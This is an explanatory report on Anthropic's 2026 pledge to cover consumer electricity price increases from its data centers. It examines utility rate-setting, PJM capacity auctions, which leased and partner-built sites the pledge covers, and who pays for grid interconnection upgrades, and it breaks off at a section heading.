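# Anthropic's pledge to cover consumer electricity price increases caused by its data centers

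## What Anthropic promised and what makes up an electricity bill

On February 11, 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude AI models, promised to cover the electricity price increases its data centers cause for American consumers. A data center is a building or campus full of servers, and the largest ones that train and run AI models draw as much power as a city. KOAA's *Amid rising power bills, Anthropic vows to cover costs*, a local television report, cited federal data showing that the average household bill had already risen nearly 10% in 2025. Lawmakers in Congress and in New York had introduced legislation to make data centers pay more or to pause new ones, and OpenAI and Microsoft had already made their own pledges.

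NBC News' *Anthropic to cover costs of electricity price increases from its data centers* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that "the costs of powering our models should fall on Anthropic, not everyday Americans." Anthropic's announcement is more detailed than this statement of principle and, in places, more guarded.

### The four commitments

Anthropic committed itself to four things:

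- **Grid upgrades.** It will pay for 100% of the upgrades needed to connect its data centers to the grid, through higher monthly electricity charges. This includes the shares of the cost that other customers would otherwise bear.
- **New power and price effects.** It will work to bring "net-new" generation online to match its data centers' needs, meaning power supply that would not exist without the buyer's commitment. Where that supply is not yet running, it will work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover" the effect of its demand on prices.
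- **Peak demand.** It is investing in curtailment systems, which cut a data center's power use for a while when the grid is strained, and in tools that help the grid run more efficiently.
- **Communities.** It will invest in the places where it builds, through jobs, water-efficient cooling and local partnerships.

Anthropic combines "will pay" with a number only in its commitment on grid upgrades. For new generation, it uses "will work to", which a company can honor just by trying. The peak-demand commitment describes an investment under way but doesn't specify how much the data centers will cut their power use or how often. The community commitment doesn't directly affect anyone's bill.

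The wording on price effects is harder to classify. The announcement opens by stating that Anthropic "will cover" the increases, but the detailed version limits this to price effects "where new generation isn't online". Read literally, Anthropic would owe consumers nothing under this commitment for a data center with enough new generation online, even if local prices rose anyway. The amount owed also depends on an estimate that nobody has made yet, and the announcement does not specify a method for making it. These terms apply in full only to data centers that Anthropic develops with partners for its own workloads. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, the company is "exploring further ways" to address the effects.

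The announcement contains no dollar amounts, deadlines or named utilities. Justine Calma noted in The Verge that Anthropic gave no details of any agreements with energy companies.

Anthropic pledged to cover the part of other households' electricity bills that is higher because of its data centers, but some press coverage described a different promise. Plautz (2026), in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, wrote that the company would cover the full cost of the electricity its data centers use, which every utility customer already does for its own electricity. NBC News overstated the pledge by reporting that Anthropic would ensure that consumer electricity costs "remain steady". Bills also rise because of fuel prices, storms and aging equipment, and Anthropic did not offer to cover those increases. Reuters' *Anthropic to shoulder some costs as data center expansions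 threaten* (2026) was more accurate because it specified "some" costs.

### What a household pays for

To judge a promise about price increases, readers need to know which prices it covers. A household electricity bill usually shows a single total, or a charge per kilowatt-hour plus a fixed monthly fee, but it is made up of four main costs.

*Energy* is the cost of fuel and of running power plants. *Capacity* is the cost of having enough power plants ready for the few hours of the year when demand peaks, whether or not they run the rest of the time. *Transmission* is the cost of the high-voltage network that carries power over long distances. *Distribution* is the cost of the local network of substations, poles, transformers and meters that delivers it to customers. The bill also covers taxes, billing and public programs such as help for low-income customers.

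The proportions vary a lot by place and year. PJM, which operates the grid and the power markets in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and in the District of Columbia, estimated that in 2024 energy made up about 59% of the wholesale cost of electricity in its region, capacity about 7%, and the services that keep the grid in balance about 3%. Most of the rest is transmission. These figures exclude distribution, which is a retail cost that local utilities add. Capacity prices have since risen several times over, so the 7% is out of date as a guide to current bills.

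Who sets these prices depends on the state. In much of the Southeast and the West, one utility holds a monopoly over its territory and owns everything from the power plant to the meter. Its rates include the cost of its plants, so customers pay for capacity without seeing a separate price for it. In other states, including Pennsylvania, Ohio and Texas, lawmakers separated power generation from delivery. Independent companies own the plants and sell into a wholesale market, and the local utility keeps its monopoly only over the wires. Some states don't fit either model exactly. Virginia and West Virginia belong to PJM, but their main utilities still own power plants, and Texas has a competitive energy market but no capacity market.

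In both kinds of state a public utility commission, a state body whose members the governor, the legislature or the voters choose, regulates the monopoly part. It does so in a rate case, a proceeding much like a trial. The utility files its costs and asks for an increase; the commission's staff, consumer advocates and large customers contest the figures; and the commission decides how much money the utility may collect in a year. The usual formula for that sum, the revenue requirement, is:

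*revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed rate of return)*

The rate base is the value of the utility's investments, less the depreciation that customers have already paid. A large construction project therefore reaches bills slowly and stays on them for a long time. In its first full year, a hypothetical $100 million substation with a 40-year life and an allowed return of 7% would add about $9.5 million to the revenue requirement before taxes, made up of $2.5 million of depreciation and $7 million of return. The annual charge would then shrink as the substation lost book value, but customers would keep paying for 40 years, even if the data center that needed the substation closed before then.

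After setting the total, the commission divides it among classes of customers, typically residential, commercial and industrial. This step, called cost allocation, can matter as much as the total to ratepayers (anyone who pays a utility for electricity, here mostly households and small businesses). Commissions have begun to put data centers in a separate class. Virginia's commission approved a new class for very large customers in November 2025, as Quartz (2026) reported. These customers must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution demand they contract for, even if they use less.

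State commissions control only part of the bill. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale markets and most transmission rates, and state commissions generally have to let utilities pass those costs on to customers. A commission can therefore do much more to shield households from a data center's effect on distribution costs than from its effect on wholesale prices.

### Two ways a data center raises other people's bills

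Anthropic named two routes by which data centers can push up consumer prices, and they correspond to different parts of the bill.

One way a data center can affect other customers' bills is through the shared grid. A large new customer may need a longer transmission line, a bigger substation or stronger equipment many miles from its own site. Other customers are unaffected if the rules assign all of that cost to the data center, but if the rules treat some of the work as an improvement to the common network, its cost enters the rate base and everyone pays a share. A data center can also lower the rate for everyone else if it pays its full allocated share of an existing network, because the network's fixed costs are spread over more kilowatt-hours. The net effect depends on the size of the upgrades and how costs are allocated, so it can differ between neighboring utilities.

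A data center can also raise household bills through the electricity market, even if it pays its own bill in full. Grid operators run the cheapest available plants first and turn to more expensive ones as demand rises. The most expensive plant they need sets the energy price for that hour, and every buyer in the market pays it. If a new data center's demand requires a more expensive plant, the price rises for all the electricity sold in that hour, including what households were already using. Anthropic has said it will estimate and cover this demand-driven price effect.

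The same thing happens, with larger jumps, in a capacity market. FERC's *Understanding Wholesale Capacity Markets* lists four regions that have one: New England, New York, the Midcontinent region and PJM. A capacity market does not pay for energy. It pays power suppliers for a commitment to be able to produce when needed, and PJM's *Capacity Market (RPM)* compares the arrangement to an insurance policy. In simplified form, PJM's auction works as follows:

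1. PJM forecasts the highest demand its region will face in a future year, normally three years ahead, and adds a reserve margin.
2. Owners of power plants and batteries offer their capacity at a price. So do customers who are willing to cut their use on request.
3. PJM accepts the offers from the cheapest upward until it has covered the requirement or run out of offers. The point where supply meets the requirement sets one price, in dollars per megawatt per day, which every accepted supplier receives.
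4. PJM charges the cost to the companies that supply consumers, roughly in proportion to their customers' use at the peak, and those companies pass it on.

When supply is plentiful, the price is low and an extra gigawatt of demand hardly changes it, but when supply is scarce, few offers are left to accept and the same gigawatt can raise the price a lot. PJM's region went from plentiful to scarce supply in a single auction. Resources' *Why Prices Soared in a Recent Auction* puts the total cost of the July 2024 auction at $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion in the one before. Data centers were not the only reason. The Congressional Research Service attributed the high prices to shrinking supply, growing demand and changes in the auction's rules, and reported that observers disagree about how much each contributed.

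Capacity has remained scarce. In July 2026, PJM (2026) announced that its auction for the year beginning in June 2028 had secured 138,318 megawatts at $325 per megawatt-day, for a total of $16.4 billion. That was 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability standard, and only 525 megawatts came from new plants or upgrades to old ones. PJM, the region's governors and FERC had agreed to cap the price. Without the cap, the price would have reached nearly $555 across most of the region and the total cost would have been $29.7 billion, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. PJM's forecast of peak demand had grown by about 2 gigawatts since the previous auction, and a PJM executive attributed most of that growth to data centers.

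Households pay only part of the $16.4 billion. Utilities that own their plants and suppliers with long-term contracts are partly or wholly insulated from the auction price. CSIS's *Soaring Capacity Prices and Changing Economics of Electric Reliability* notes that the effect on an individual bill depends on who the supplier is and how it buys its power. Consumers won't start paying the July 2026 price until June 2028. By then, some of the data centers in the forecast may be running and others may not have started construction.

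### Where the 50 gigawatts come from

Anthropic justified the pledge by saying it expects AI in the United States to need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity within several years. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. The estimate covers all AI companies in the country, and Anthropic did not say what share would be its own.

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a July policy paper that argued for faster permits and grid connections, explains the reasoning behind the number. The paper gave 2028 as the date for reaching it, which the February pledge replaced with "the next several years". The number covered only electric capacity for AI training (developing a model) and inference (using it), not the ordinary data centers behind websites and company software.

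The paper did not build a model of its own to reach 50 gigawatts. It set three outside estimates for 2028 side by side and chose a round number near the bottom of what they implied:

- The research firm SemiAnalysis expected AI computing equipment to draw about 80 gigawatts worldwide, 56 of them in the United States, before counting cooling.
- The RAND Corporation projected 117 gigawatts for AI worldwide. The United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use, and a similar share of RAND's total would be a little over 50 gigawatts.
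- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated 74 to 132 gigawatts for all US data centers, most of it for AI.

A second calculation in the same paper gives a similar figure. Anthropic expected to use a 5-gigawatt data center for a single training run in 2028. If a handful of American companies did the same, training alone would take 20 to 25 gigawatts, and the paper cited expectations that inference would need at least as much again.

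The three outside estimates do not measure the same thing. SemiAnalysis counted the power drawn by computing equipment, while the Berkeley figure covers whole facilities. Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a large number, since its paper was meant to persuade the government to clear the way for construction. Even so, forecasts from 2026 suggest that 50 gigawatts was not inflated. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) puts total US data center capacity at 118 gigawatts in 2030, 52% more than the firm had forecast seven months earlier. More than half of that capacity, or more than 59 gigawatts, would go to AI.

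In an update to the Berkeley laboratory's work, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that US data centers will use 464 terawatt-hours in 2028 and 649 in 2030. It estimates that data centers use only about half of the grid connection they ask for, so the 2030 figure translates into 148 gigawatts of connections. The same conversion gives roughly 106 gigawatts for 2028. AI servers account for 55% of the energy in the 2030 forecast. If their share were about the same in 2028, AI would need about 58 gigawatts that year. This is a rough calculation, and the 2028 share is probably lower, but the result is close to Anthropic's number.

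The main doubt is about the date. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the research group Epoch AI also forecast more than 50 gigawatts for AI in the United States, but by 2030, S&P Global reported in August 2025. For US data centers as a whole, the highest and lowest estimates of capacity in 2030 differ by about 100 gigawatts, according to Utility Dive.

Anthropic's 50-gigawatt figure for the AI sector is a total, although KOAA reported that the sector could need 50 gigawatts of "additional" capacity, a word Anthropic did not use. Part of that total already exists, since EPRI and Epoch AI put AI's power demand at about 5 gigawatts in mid-2025. Also, 50 gigawatts of data center capacity is not the same as 50 gigawatts of new power plants. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) notes that new data centers take several years to ramp up and that their actual peak is typically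 well below the stated maximum.

### A hypothetical data center

A sector-wide total says little about what one data center does to one region's bills. For that it helps to have a fixed example, and a hypothetical data center with a capacity of 1 gigawatt will serve. Suppose that over the year it draws 80% of that capacity on average. Its annual consumption is then:

*1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = 7,008 gigawatt-hours, or about 7 terawatt-hours*

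That is close to 4% of the 192 terawatt-hours that Smith and colleagues estimate all US data centers used in 2024. EPRI equates 1 gigawatt with the demand of about 800,000 average homes.

The hypothetical site's size is realistic. Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power*, a dataset of the largest AI sites, projected that the data center Amazon is building for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, would reach 1,037 megawatts in October 2026. The 80% assumption is on the high side. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) assumes 70% for data centers in general, at which the hypothetical site would use 6.1 terawatt-hours a year. At the Berkeley laboratory's 50% of connection capacity, it would use only 4.4.

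If the hypothetical data center were in PJM and drew its full gigawatt when the region's demand peaks, its own capacity charge would be roughly $119 million a year at $325 per megawatt-day. It would pay this as part of its electricity bill with or without a pledge. But each $1 increase in the auction price costs the buyers of PJM's 138,318 megawatts a total of about $50 million a year. If the data center raised the price by $5, a number chosen only for illustration, the other buyers would pay up to $250 million more a year, about twice the data center's own capacity charge. Buyers with their own plants or fixed contracts would avoid some of that increase.

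Another gigawatt of demand could not have raised the capacity price in the July 2026 auction, because the price was already at the cap. It would instead have widened the region's shortfall from 6.8 gigawatts to nearly 8.

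## Which data centers the promise covers

Anthropic rents most of its computing power from companies that own the buildings, the chips or both, so the pledge's scope depends on how it applies to other companies' property. Anthropic makes the four commitments directly where it works "with partners to develop data centers for handling our own workloads", meaning computing jobs such as training a model or answering users' questions. Where it leases capacity "from existing data centers", it is only "exploring further ways" to address price effects.

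These sentences treat developing and leasing separately, but a company can do both at the same site by helping to plan a new building and then renting it for 20 years. The leasing sentence applies only to "existing" data centers, so a building that a landlord puts up later and rents to Anthropic doesn't quite fit either description. Anthropic didn't define "develop" or "existing", and it set no cutoff date. For leased capacity, it mentioned effects on prices but not grid upgrades, and the word "exploring" does not commit it to paying anything.

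### Sites that Anthropic develops with partners

The direct commitments most clearly fit a program that Anthropic (2025) announced in November 2025, three months before the pledge. The program is a $50 billion investment in data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a company that develops and runs AI computing sites. Anthropic called the facilities "custom built for Anthropic" and expected them to open throughout 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described the program as the first major build-out that Anthropic had taken on directly instead of through a cloud company. Anthropic did not disclose the exact sites or their electricity source, as O'Brien reported in *Anthropic says new $50B investment in data centers* (2025), so outsiders have had to work out which buildings belong to the program.

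The best documented site is Lake Mariner, at a former coal plant in Barker, New York. TeraWulf, which turns old industrial sites into data centers, owns the campus. Fluidstack rents buildings there under ten-year leases, and Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's rent, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025). AI XPV Platform owns the chips, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* lists Anthropic only as the "likely" user. Even this site fits the word "develop" only loosely, because crews began clearing land in June 2025 and Fluidstack signed its leases that August, before Anthropic had announced any program with Fluidstack.

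Fluidstack has also leased a building for Anthropic's use at River Bend, the Louisiana campus of the energy company Hut 8. ICT Business' *Anthropic Signs New US Data Center Power Deal* reports that the lease covers 245 megawatts and is worth $7 billion over 15 years, and that the whole partnership could reach 2,295 megawatts. Hut 8 aims to start commissioning the building in early 2027, according to Particle.news' *Hut 8 Strikes Google-Backed $7 Billion AI Data Center Deal*.

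The Texas part of the program is less certain. One candidate is a 168-megawatt data center in Abernathy, where TeraWulf is selling its 50.1% stake to a group led by Fluidstack (Data Center Frontier, *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*). Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, cites reports that Anthropic would lease Google-designed chips for data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Those locations would fit all three of these sites and add one more.

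Anthropic has since applied the pledge to data centers that it will neither own nor mainly fund. In August 2026 it set up a platform, Theseus Infrastructure, with Macquarie Asset Management, an Australian-owned investment firm, and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. According to Macquarie (2026), its funds and GIC will own the platform and provide most of the equity. Anthropic will help find and develop the sites and will be their main tenant, and it "will cover electricity price increases that consumers otherwise may face from these sites" (see also Dina, 2026). The partners named no sites and gave no capacity. Having made this commitment, Anthropic can't easily argue that a data center falls outside the pledge just because somebody else owns it.

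### Capacity that Anthropic leases

Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest known site that serves Anthropic. Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Anthropic has also agreed to take up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years (Askayo, 2026, *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*). Another agreement, with Google and the chip company Broadcom, covers 5 gigawatts of TPUs, Google's AI chips. Introl's *Anthropic's $50 Billion Data Center Plan* reports that Anthropic has also committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. The companies have tied little of this capacity to particular buildings.

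The clearest example of an "existing" data center is Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, which SpaceX's AI business built and filled with chips before Anthropic became a customer. According to SpaceX's share-offering documents, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and its larger successor, Colossus 2, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1. Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts in operation in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, but Anthropic's share is unknown.

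Anthropic also rents computing power from smaller cloud companies. In August 2026 it agreed to pay London-based Nscale about $45 billion over six years for capacity in the first building of the Monarch campus in West Virginia, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026). Kahn (2026) mentions another deal, with Lambda, in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

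The table lists the main known sites and contracts. Most capacities are for IT power, the electricity that goes to chips and other computing equipment. The grid also has to supply power for cooling and other losses.

| Site or contract | Place | Megawatts | Start or status | Owner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | Barker, New York | 42 in August 2026; 378 projected | May 2026; full size in early 2027 | TeraWulf | Epoch AI |
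| River Bend | Louisiana | 245 at first | Early 2027 | Hut 8 | ICT Business, Particle.news |
| Theseus | US at first; sites not named | Not disclosed | Announced August 2026 | Macquarie funds and GIC | Macquarie |
| Hawesville | Kentucky | 401 | Late 2027 | TeraWulf | Data Center Frontier |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037; 1,925 projected | June 2025; full size in 2028 | Amazon | Epoch AI |
| Monarch, first building | West Virginia | About 460 | Deal reported August 2026 | Nscale | Channel Insider |
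| Colossus 1 | Memphis, Tennessee | 340 | Anthropic a customer since May 2026 | SpaceX | Epoch AI |
| Colossus 2 | Memphis area | Unknown share of 946 | Anthropic a customer since May 2026 | SpaceX | Epoch AI |
| Google and Broadcom chips | Sites mostly not named | 5,000 | Agreed by May 2026 | Varies | Askayo |
| Microsoft cloud | Sites not named | Not disclosed | Agreed by late 2025 | Microsoft | Introl |

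When Anthropic made its promise in February 2026, none of the partner-developed sites in the table was running. All the capacity known to be serving the company at that point was leased.

### The move toward dedicated facilities

That balance is shifting. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the filing's disclosures about data centers. Under its newer approach, called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in dedicated facilities that other companies operate for it, instead of buying finished computing power from a cloud company. Its strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator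 investments" (accelerators are AI chips).

Outside partners secure the land, power and buildings and then manage the sites, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic expects Direct to make up a growing share of its computing investment. There was a sign of this in June 2026, before the filing, when Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relayed a report that the company had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases in the United States, totaling over 1 gigawatt, at sites it would operate itself.

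Anthropic said in the filing that its first Direct facility began operating in 2026 and named a Fluidstack company as a provider of development and operations services. Global Data Center Hub does not give the facility's location. It may be Lake Mariner, which fits the description because Fluidstack leases the buildings, a separate company owns the chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the first building was running by the end of May. Another Fluidstack site could also fit.

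By June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. These leases start between 2026 and 2028. In the same six months, Anthropic spent $482 million on its own property and equipment, less than 0.2% of the $321.4 billion. Some of its power and data center arrangements have initial terms of 20 years, and some planned sites will rely on their own gas plants.

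How many gigawatts the $321.4 billion covers depends on what Anthropic is leasing, which isn't known. The Hawesville lease, for a building without chips, comes to about $2.4 million per megawatt per year. The Nscale contract, which includes computing equipment, comes to about $16 million per megawatt per year. At Hawesville's price over 20 years, $321.4 billion would rent 6.8 gigawatts of buildings. At Nscale's price over six years, it would buy 3.3 gigawatts of computing power. Anthropic's leases probably cover a mix of buildings and chips.

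Anthropic also restated the pledge in the filing, as a public commitment to cover the price increases that "its data centers" cause consumers, including increases from grid infrastructure. The passage, as Global Data Center Hub reports it, does not specify which data centers count as "its" own. Direct facilities probably qualify, because they are new, serve only Anthropic and exist through arrangements with partners. Paying rent for them does not make them "existing data centers" as the February announcement uses the term.

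### Cases that the wording does not settle

In July 2026 Anthropic signed a 20-year lease, worth about $19 billion to TeraWulf, for a dedicated building in Hawesville, Kentucky. Quartz (2026) reported that the first power should arrive in late 2027. TeraWulf expects to own, develop and operate the campus, so on a strict reading it is the developer and Anthropic is only a tenant. But the building was not yet a working data center when Anthropic signed, so the sentence about existing data centers doesn't apply either. The closest comparison is Theseus, where Anthropic accepted the full commitment. The main difference is that Anthropic will help choose the Theseus sites, while Hawesville was already a TeraWulf project.

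New Carlisle is harder to classify because construction there began before the pledge and will continue long after it. By Epoch AI's estimates, 626 megawatts were running in February 2026. Another 411 opened later that year, and 888 more should follow in 2028, in buildings on a site that was still taking shape when Anthropic made the pledge. If "existing" means existing on February 11, 2026, two-thirds of the planned capacity is new. The campus is also part of Project Rainier, a joint effort by Amazon and Anthropic, which seems very close to working with a partner to develop data centers for Anthropic's own workloads. But Amazon owns the chips and sells Anthropic a cloud service, which is leasing in the ordinary sense.

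The 5 gigawatts of Google and Broadcom chips could go into either kind of site. Some TPUs run in Google's own data centers. Others go into buildings that Anthropic is developing with Fluidstack, according to press reports collected by Lockwood, who tracks Fluidstack's projects. The direct commitment may therefore cover chips in the Fluidstack buildings, while the same kind of chip in Google's data centers may fall under "exploring further ways".

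### How much capacity counts

The table allows a rough calculation. Take the planned size of every site with a known capacity for Anthropic, which leaves out Colossus 2, Theseus and the cloud contracts without named sites:

*378 + 245 + 401 + 1,925 + 460 + 340 = 3,749 megawatts*

On a narrow reading, the promise covers only sites that Anthropic develops through a named partnership. These are Lake Mariner and River Bend, which have 623 megawatts, or about 17% of the total. On a broad reading, it covers any building that a company puts up mainly for Anthropic, whoever owns it. That adds Hawesville and all of New Carlisle and brings the covered capacity to 2,949 megawatts, or about 79%. New Carlisle accounts for most of the difference. If Anthropic also used all of Colossus 2, the shares would fall to 13% and 63%.

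These percentages describe the known sites and may not hold for everything Anthropic has contracted. In November 2026, the Better Data Center Project, which studies how AI companies power their data centers, attempted a fuller count in *How AI is powered*. It started from a total of 15 gigawatts under contract and matched the contracts to individual data centers and the power plants likely to serve them. It could tie only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts to specific sites, which leaves 5.4 to 9.1 gigawatts, or 36% to 61% of the total, with no known location.

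The estimate is mainly useful for showing how much is missing. The 15 gigawatts come from a tally by the news site The Information. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) describes that tally as 14.8 gigawatts signed since October 2025, with another 1 to 2 gigawatts reserved before that. The group also mentions projects linked to Anthropic in Norway and Canada, where the pledge to American consumers would not apply. Optional expansions also make any count uncertain, since the Hut 8 partnership alone could be 245 megawatts or nearly ten times that.

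Lake Mariner and River Bend make up about 4% of the 15 gigawatts. As an estimate of the share covered under a narrow reading of the promise, that is too low, because it counts all capacity without a known location as leased. If all 5 gigawatts of Google and Broadcom chips went into partner-developed buildings, they alone would be a third of the total.

Much of the capacity does not exist yet. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 5 in 2026, rising to 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. The sites in the table account for at most about half of the 2026 figure, even with all of Colossus 2 included.

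A firmer estimate of the share would require a list of the sites Anthropic considers covered, with each site's maximum draw from the grid and, where Anthropic shares a building, its part of the load. It would also require the locations behind the Amazon, Google and Microsoft contracts. Neither the pledge nor the Theseus announcement includes such a list, and the dollar figures in the stock-offering filing can't substitute for one.

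### Should the landlord or the tenant pay?

The choice between the readings depends on who is responsible for a rented data center's effect on other people's bills. There is a decent case that the landlord is. The owner usually picks the location and deals with the utility, often before it has a tenant, and a later tenant cannot undo a commitment to a strained part of the grid. Chris Crosby, who runs the developer Compass Data Centers, told Allison Clements, a former member of FERC, on her podcast that his company does its land and power work on speculation and negotiates electricity agreements that its clients "eventually inherit".

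Electricity demand may also stay the same when a tenant leaves. Colossus 1 was there before Anthropic arrived, and SpaceX said in its filing that it can use its computing resources for its own AI products. If Anthropic gave its 90 days' notice, SpaceX could use the chips for its own models or find another customer, and electricity demand in Memphis would change little. Making the owner responsible also avoids charging two companies for the same effect, since some cloud companies have made their own pledges.

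The argument for holding the tenant responsible begins with financing, because lenders fund new buildings on the strength of a customer's promise to pay rent for 15 or 20 years. Global Data Center Hub compares Anthropic to a store chain whose lease lets a developer borrow the money to build a mall. Without the lease, the building might never go up, or might go up later and smaller. Kahn notes that Anthropic owes much of its committed spending however much its own customers use, so it can't easily withdraw the demand it creates. Anthropic also decides what the chips do, so it has some control over how hard they run at a given hour.

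The tenant argument is stronger for purpose-built sites. Suppose the hypothetical 1-gigawatt data center in PJM raised the capacity price by $5 per megawatt-day, the illustrative figure used earlier, and so cost other buyers up to $250 million a year. Households would face the same increase whether Anthropic, Amazon or an investment fund owned the site. If it was built because Anthropic signed a 20-year lease, Anthropic's demand caused the increase. Excluding the site because Anthropic doesn't own it would let the company avoid the cost by leasing instead of owning.

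For older capacity, such as Colossus 1, the landlord is more clearly responsible, but the tenant still bears some responsibility. By renting the whole facility, Anthropic takes chips that another company would have used, and that company may build a replacement. The extra demand then appears at a different site, perhaps in a different state, where it is much harder to trace to Anthropic. The commitment to "exploring further ways" is weak, but it is aimed at a real problem.

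When a data center is leased, the company that pays the utility may not be the one that bears the cost. The River Bend contract is a triple-net lease, in which the tenant pays the property's taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. A landlord can pass on electricity costs in a similar way. Anthropic has already taken on power costs at sites it doesn't own. It guaranteed up to $500 million of one US data center provider's power purchases and agreed to bear fuel costs at some planned gas plants. So it could accept responsibility for a rented site even if the landlord holds the utility account. But Anthropic promised to pay for grid upgrades "through increases to our monthly electricity charges". If the utility bills the landlord, that works only if the lease passes the increase on to Anthropic.

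## Paying for grid upgrades

Anthropic's firmest commitment is to pay for "100% of the grid upgrades needed to interconnect our data centers". Interconnection is the physical and contractual connection of a data center or power plant to the grid. It requires several kinds of equipment, and the rules for who pays differ for each.

### From the utility's study to the household bill

The process starts when a developer asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts at a particular site. The utility's engineers add that demand to a computer model of the grid and test the hours of highest use, including cases where a major line has failed. If a line or transformer would overload, they list an upgrade and estimate its cost. The developer normally pays for the study. The result depends partly on who applied first. If the local grid can carry another 800 megawatts, a 600-megawatt data center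 may need no upgrades, while an identical one proposed a month later may need many.

The easiest cost to assign is that of the dedicated connection, the substation and short line that serve only the new customer. According to *Connection Costs*, a September 2025 brief from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, utilities usually charge a customer with unusual needs directly for its connection. But the rules date from a time when a typical new data center needed less than 10 megawatts and used the local distribution network, which states regulate. Data centers of 100 to 400 megawatts now connect straight to the transmission network, where FERC's rules assume that customers share the lines, so the cost of a line that serves only one data center can end up in everyone's rates.

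Network upgrades are work on the shared grid, such as putting heavier wires on an existing line, that a new load makes necessary beyond the customer's own connection. FERC makes new power plants pay for the transmission they need, and the Union of Concerned Scientists urged it in a brief to apply the same rule to large consumers. Without such a rule, all the utility's customers can end up paying.

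Grid operators spread the cost of regional lines over the widest area, because they plan these lines for several utilities and divide the cost by formula. In May 2026, Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, a state agency that represents utility customers, complained to FERC that PJM was charging Maryland for lines needed mainly by data centers in other states. The agency estimated the extra cost to Maryland homeowners at $1.6 billion over ten years, according to Energy Connects' *AI Push to Add $1.6 Billion to Maryland Power Bills, State Says* (2026).

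Costs can also pass from one utility to another within a state. *AI Data Center Build-Out Creates Unprecedented Risk to Hoosiers*, by the Indiana consumer group Citizens Action Coalition, puts the transmission upgrades for a Meta data center near Lebanon, Indiana, at $896 million. Duke Energy customers would pay $210 million of that, and AES Indiana customers $9 million. Wabash Valley Power Alliance, a power supplier, would be responsible for another $627 million. Its agreement with Meta is private, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta will repay it.

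Once a utility in PJM has decided to build a local line, the cost reaches households in four steps:

1. The utility describes the project at a monthly PJM planning meeting. The briefing is for information only, and PJM does not have to approve it.
2. PJM lists the project in its regional plan under a tracking number.
3. The utility puts the cost into a transmission rate that FERC supervises. Everyone in the local zone, which usually matches the utility's territory, pays that rate.
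4. The state commission allocates the zone's transmission costs to classes of customers.

At the last step, the commission sees a total for transmission and can't tell how much of it a single data center caused. Utilities also have a reason to keep this arrangement. In *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a Harvard Law School paper, Martin and Peskoe (2025) argue that utilities compete for data centers and can fund discounts for them by spreading the cost over the public's bills.

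Utilities don't always wait for a full rate case to recover grid spending. Duke Energy's Indiana utility has a surcharge that recovers 80% of certain grid spending as it goes along, according to the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026). The Citizens Action Coalition says Duke is using it to bill all its Indiana customers for $216 million of network upgrades for another Meta data center, in Jeffersonville.

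### Six projects out of 130

The best-known estimate of what ratepayers cover comes from the same Union of Concerned Scientists brief. Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the group, reviewed the plans that utilities in seven PJM states had presented at the monthly meetings. He identified the transmission projects needed only to connect data centers and traced them into PJM's regional plan. For 2024 he counted 130 projects, costing $4,356.3 million in total. Virginia had 60 of them ($1,988 million) and Ohio had 37 ($1,299.7 million), together about three-quarters of the total cost.

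Jacobs then looked for signs that the data centers were paying, such as utilities collecting the money in advance, keeping a separate category for customers with their own transmission connections, or recording those connection costs apart from other transmission costs. Utilities had described only six of the 130 projects as paid for by the customer. The cost of the other 124, $4.3 billion according to the brief, went into the pool that all customers pay for. He found no separate customer category in the federal filings, and no separate record of the connection costs except where state law had begun to require one.

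The $4.3 billion is a construction cost, not an annual charge. Data centers also pay transmission rates, so they will pay part of it. But the figure excludes network upgrades and regional lines that serve other customers as well as data centers. It also excludes Indiana, even though the utility that serves Amazon's New Carlisle campus there belongs to PJM.

### How far "100%" reaches

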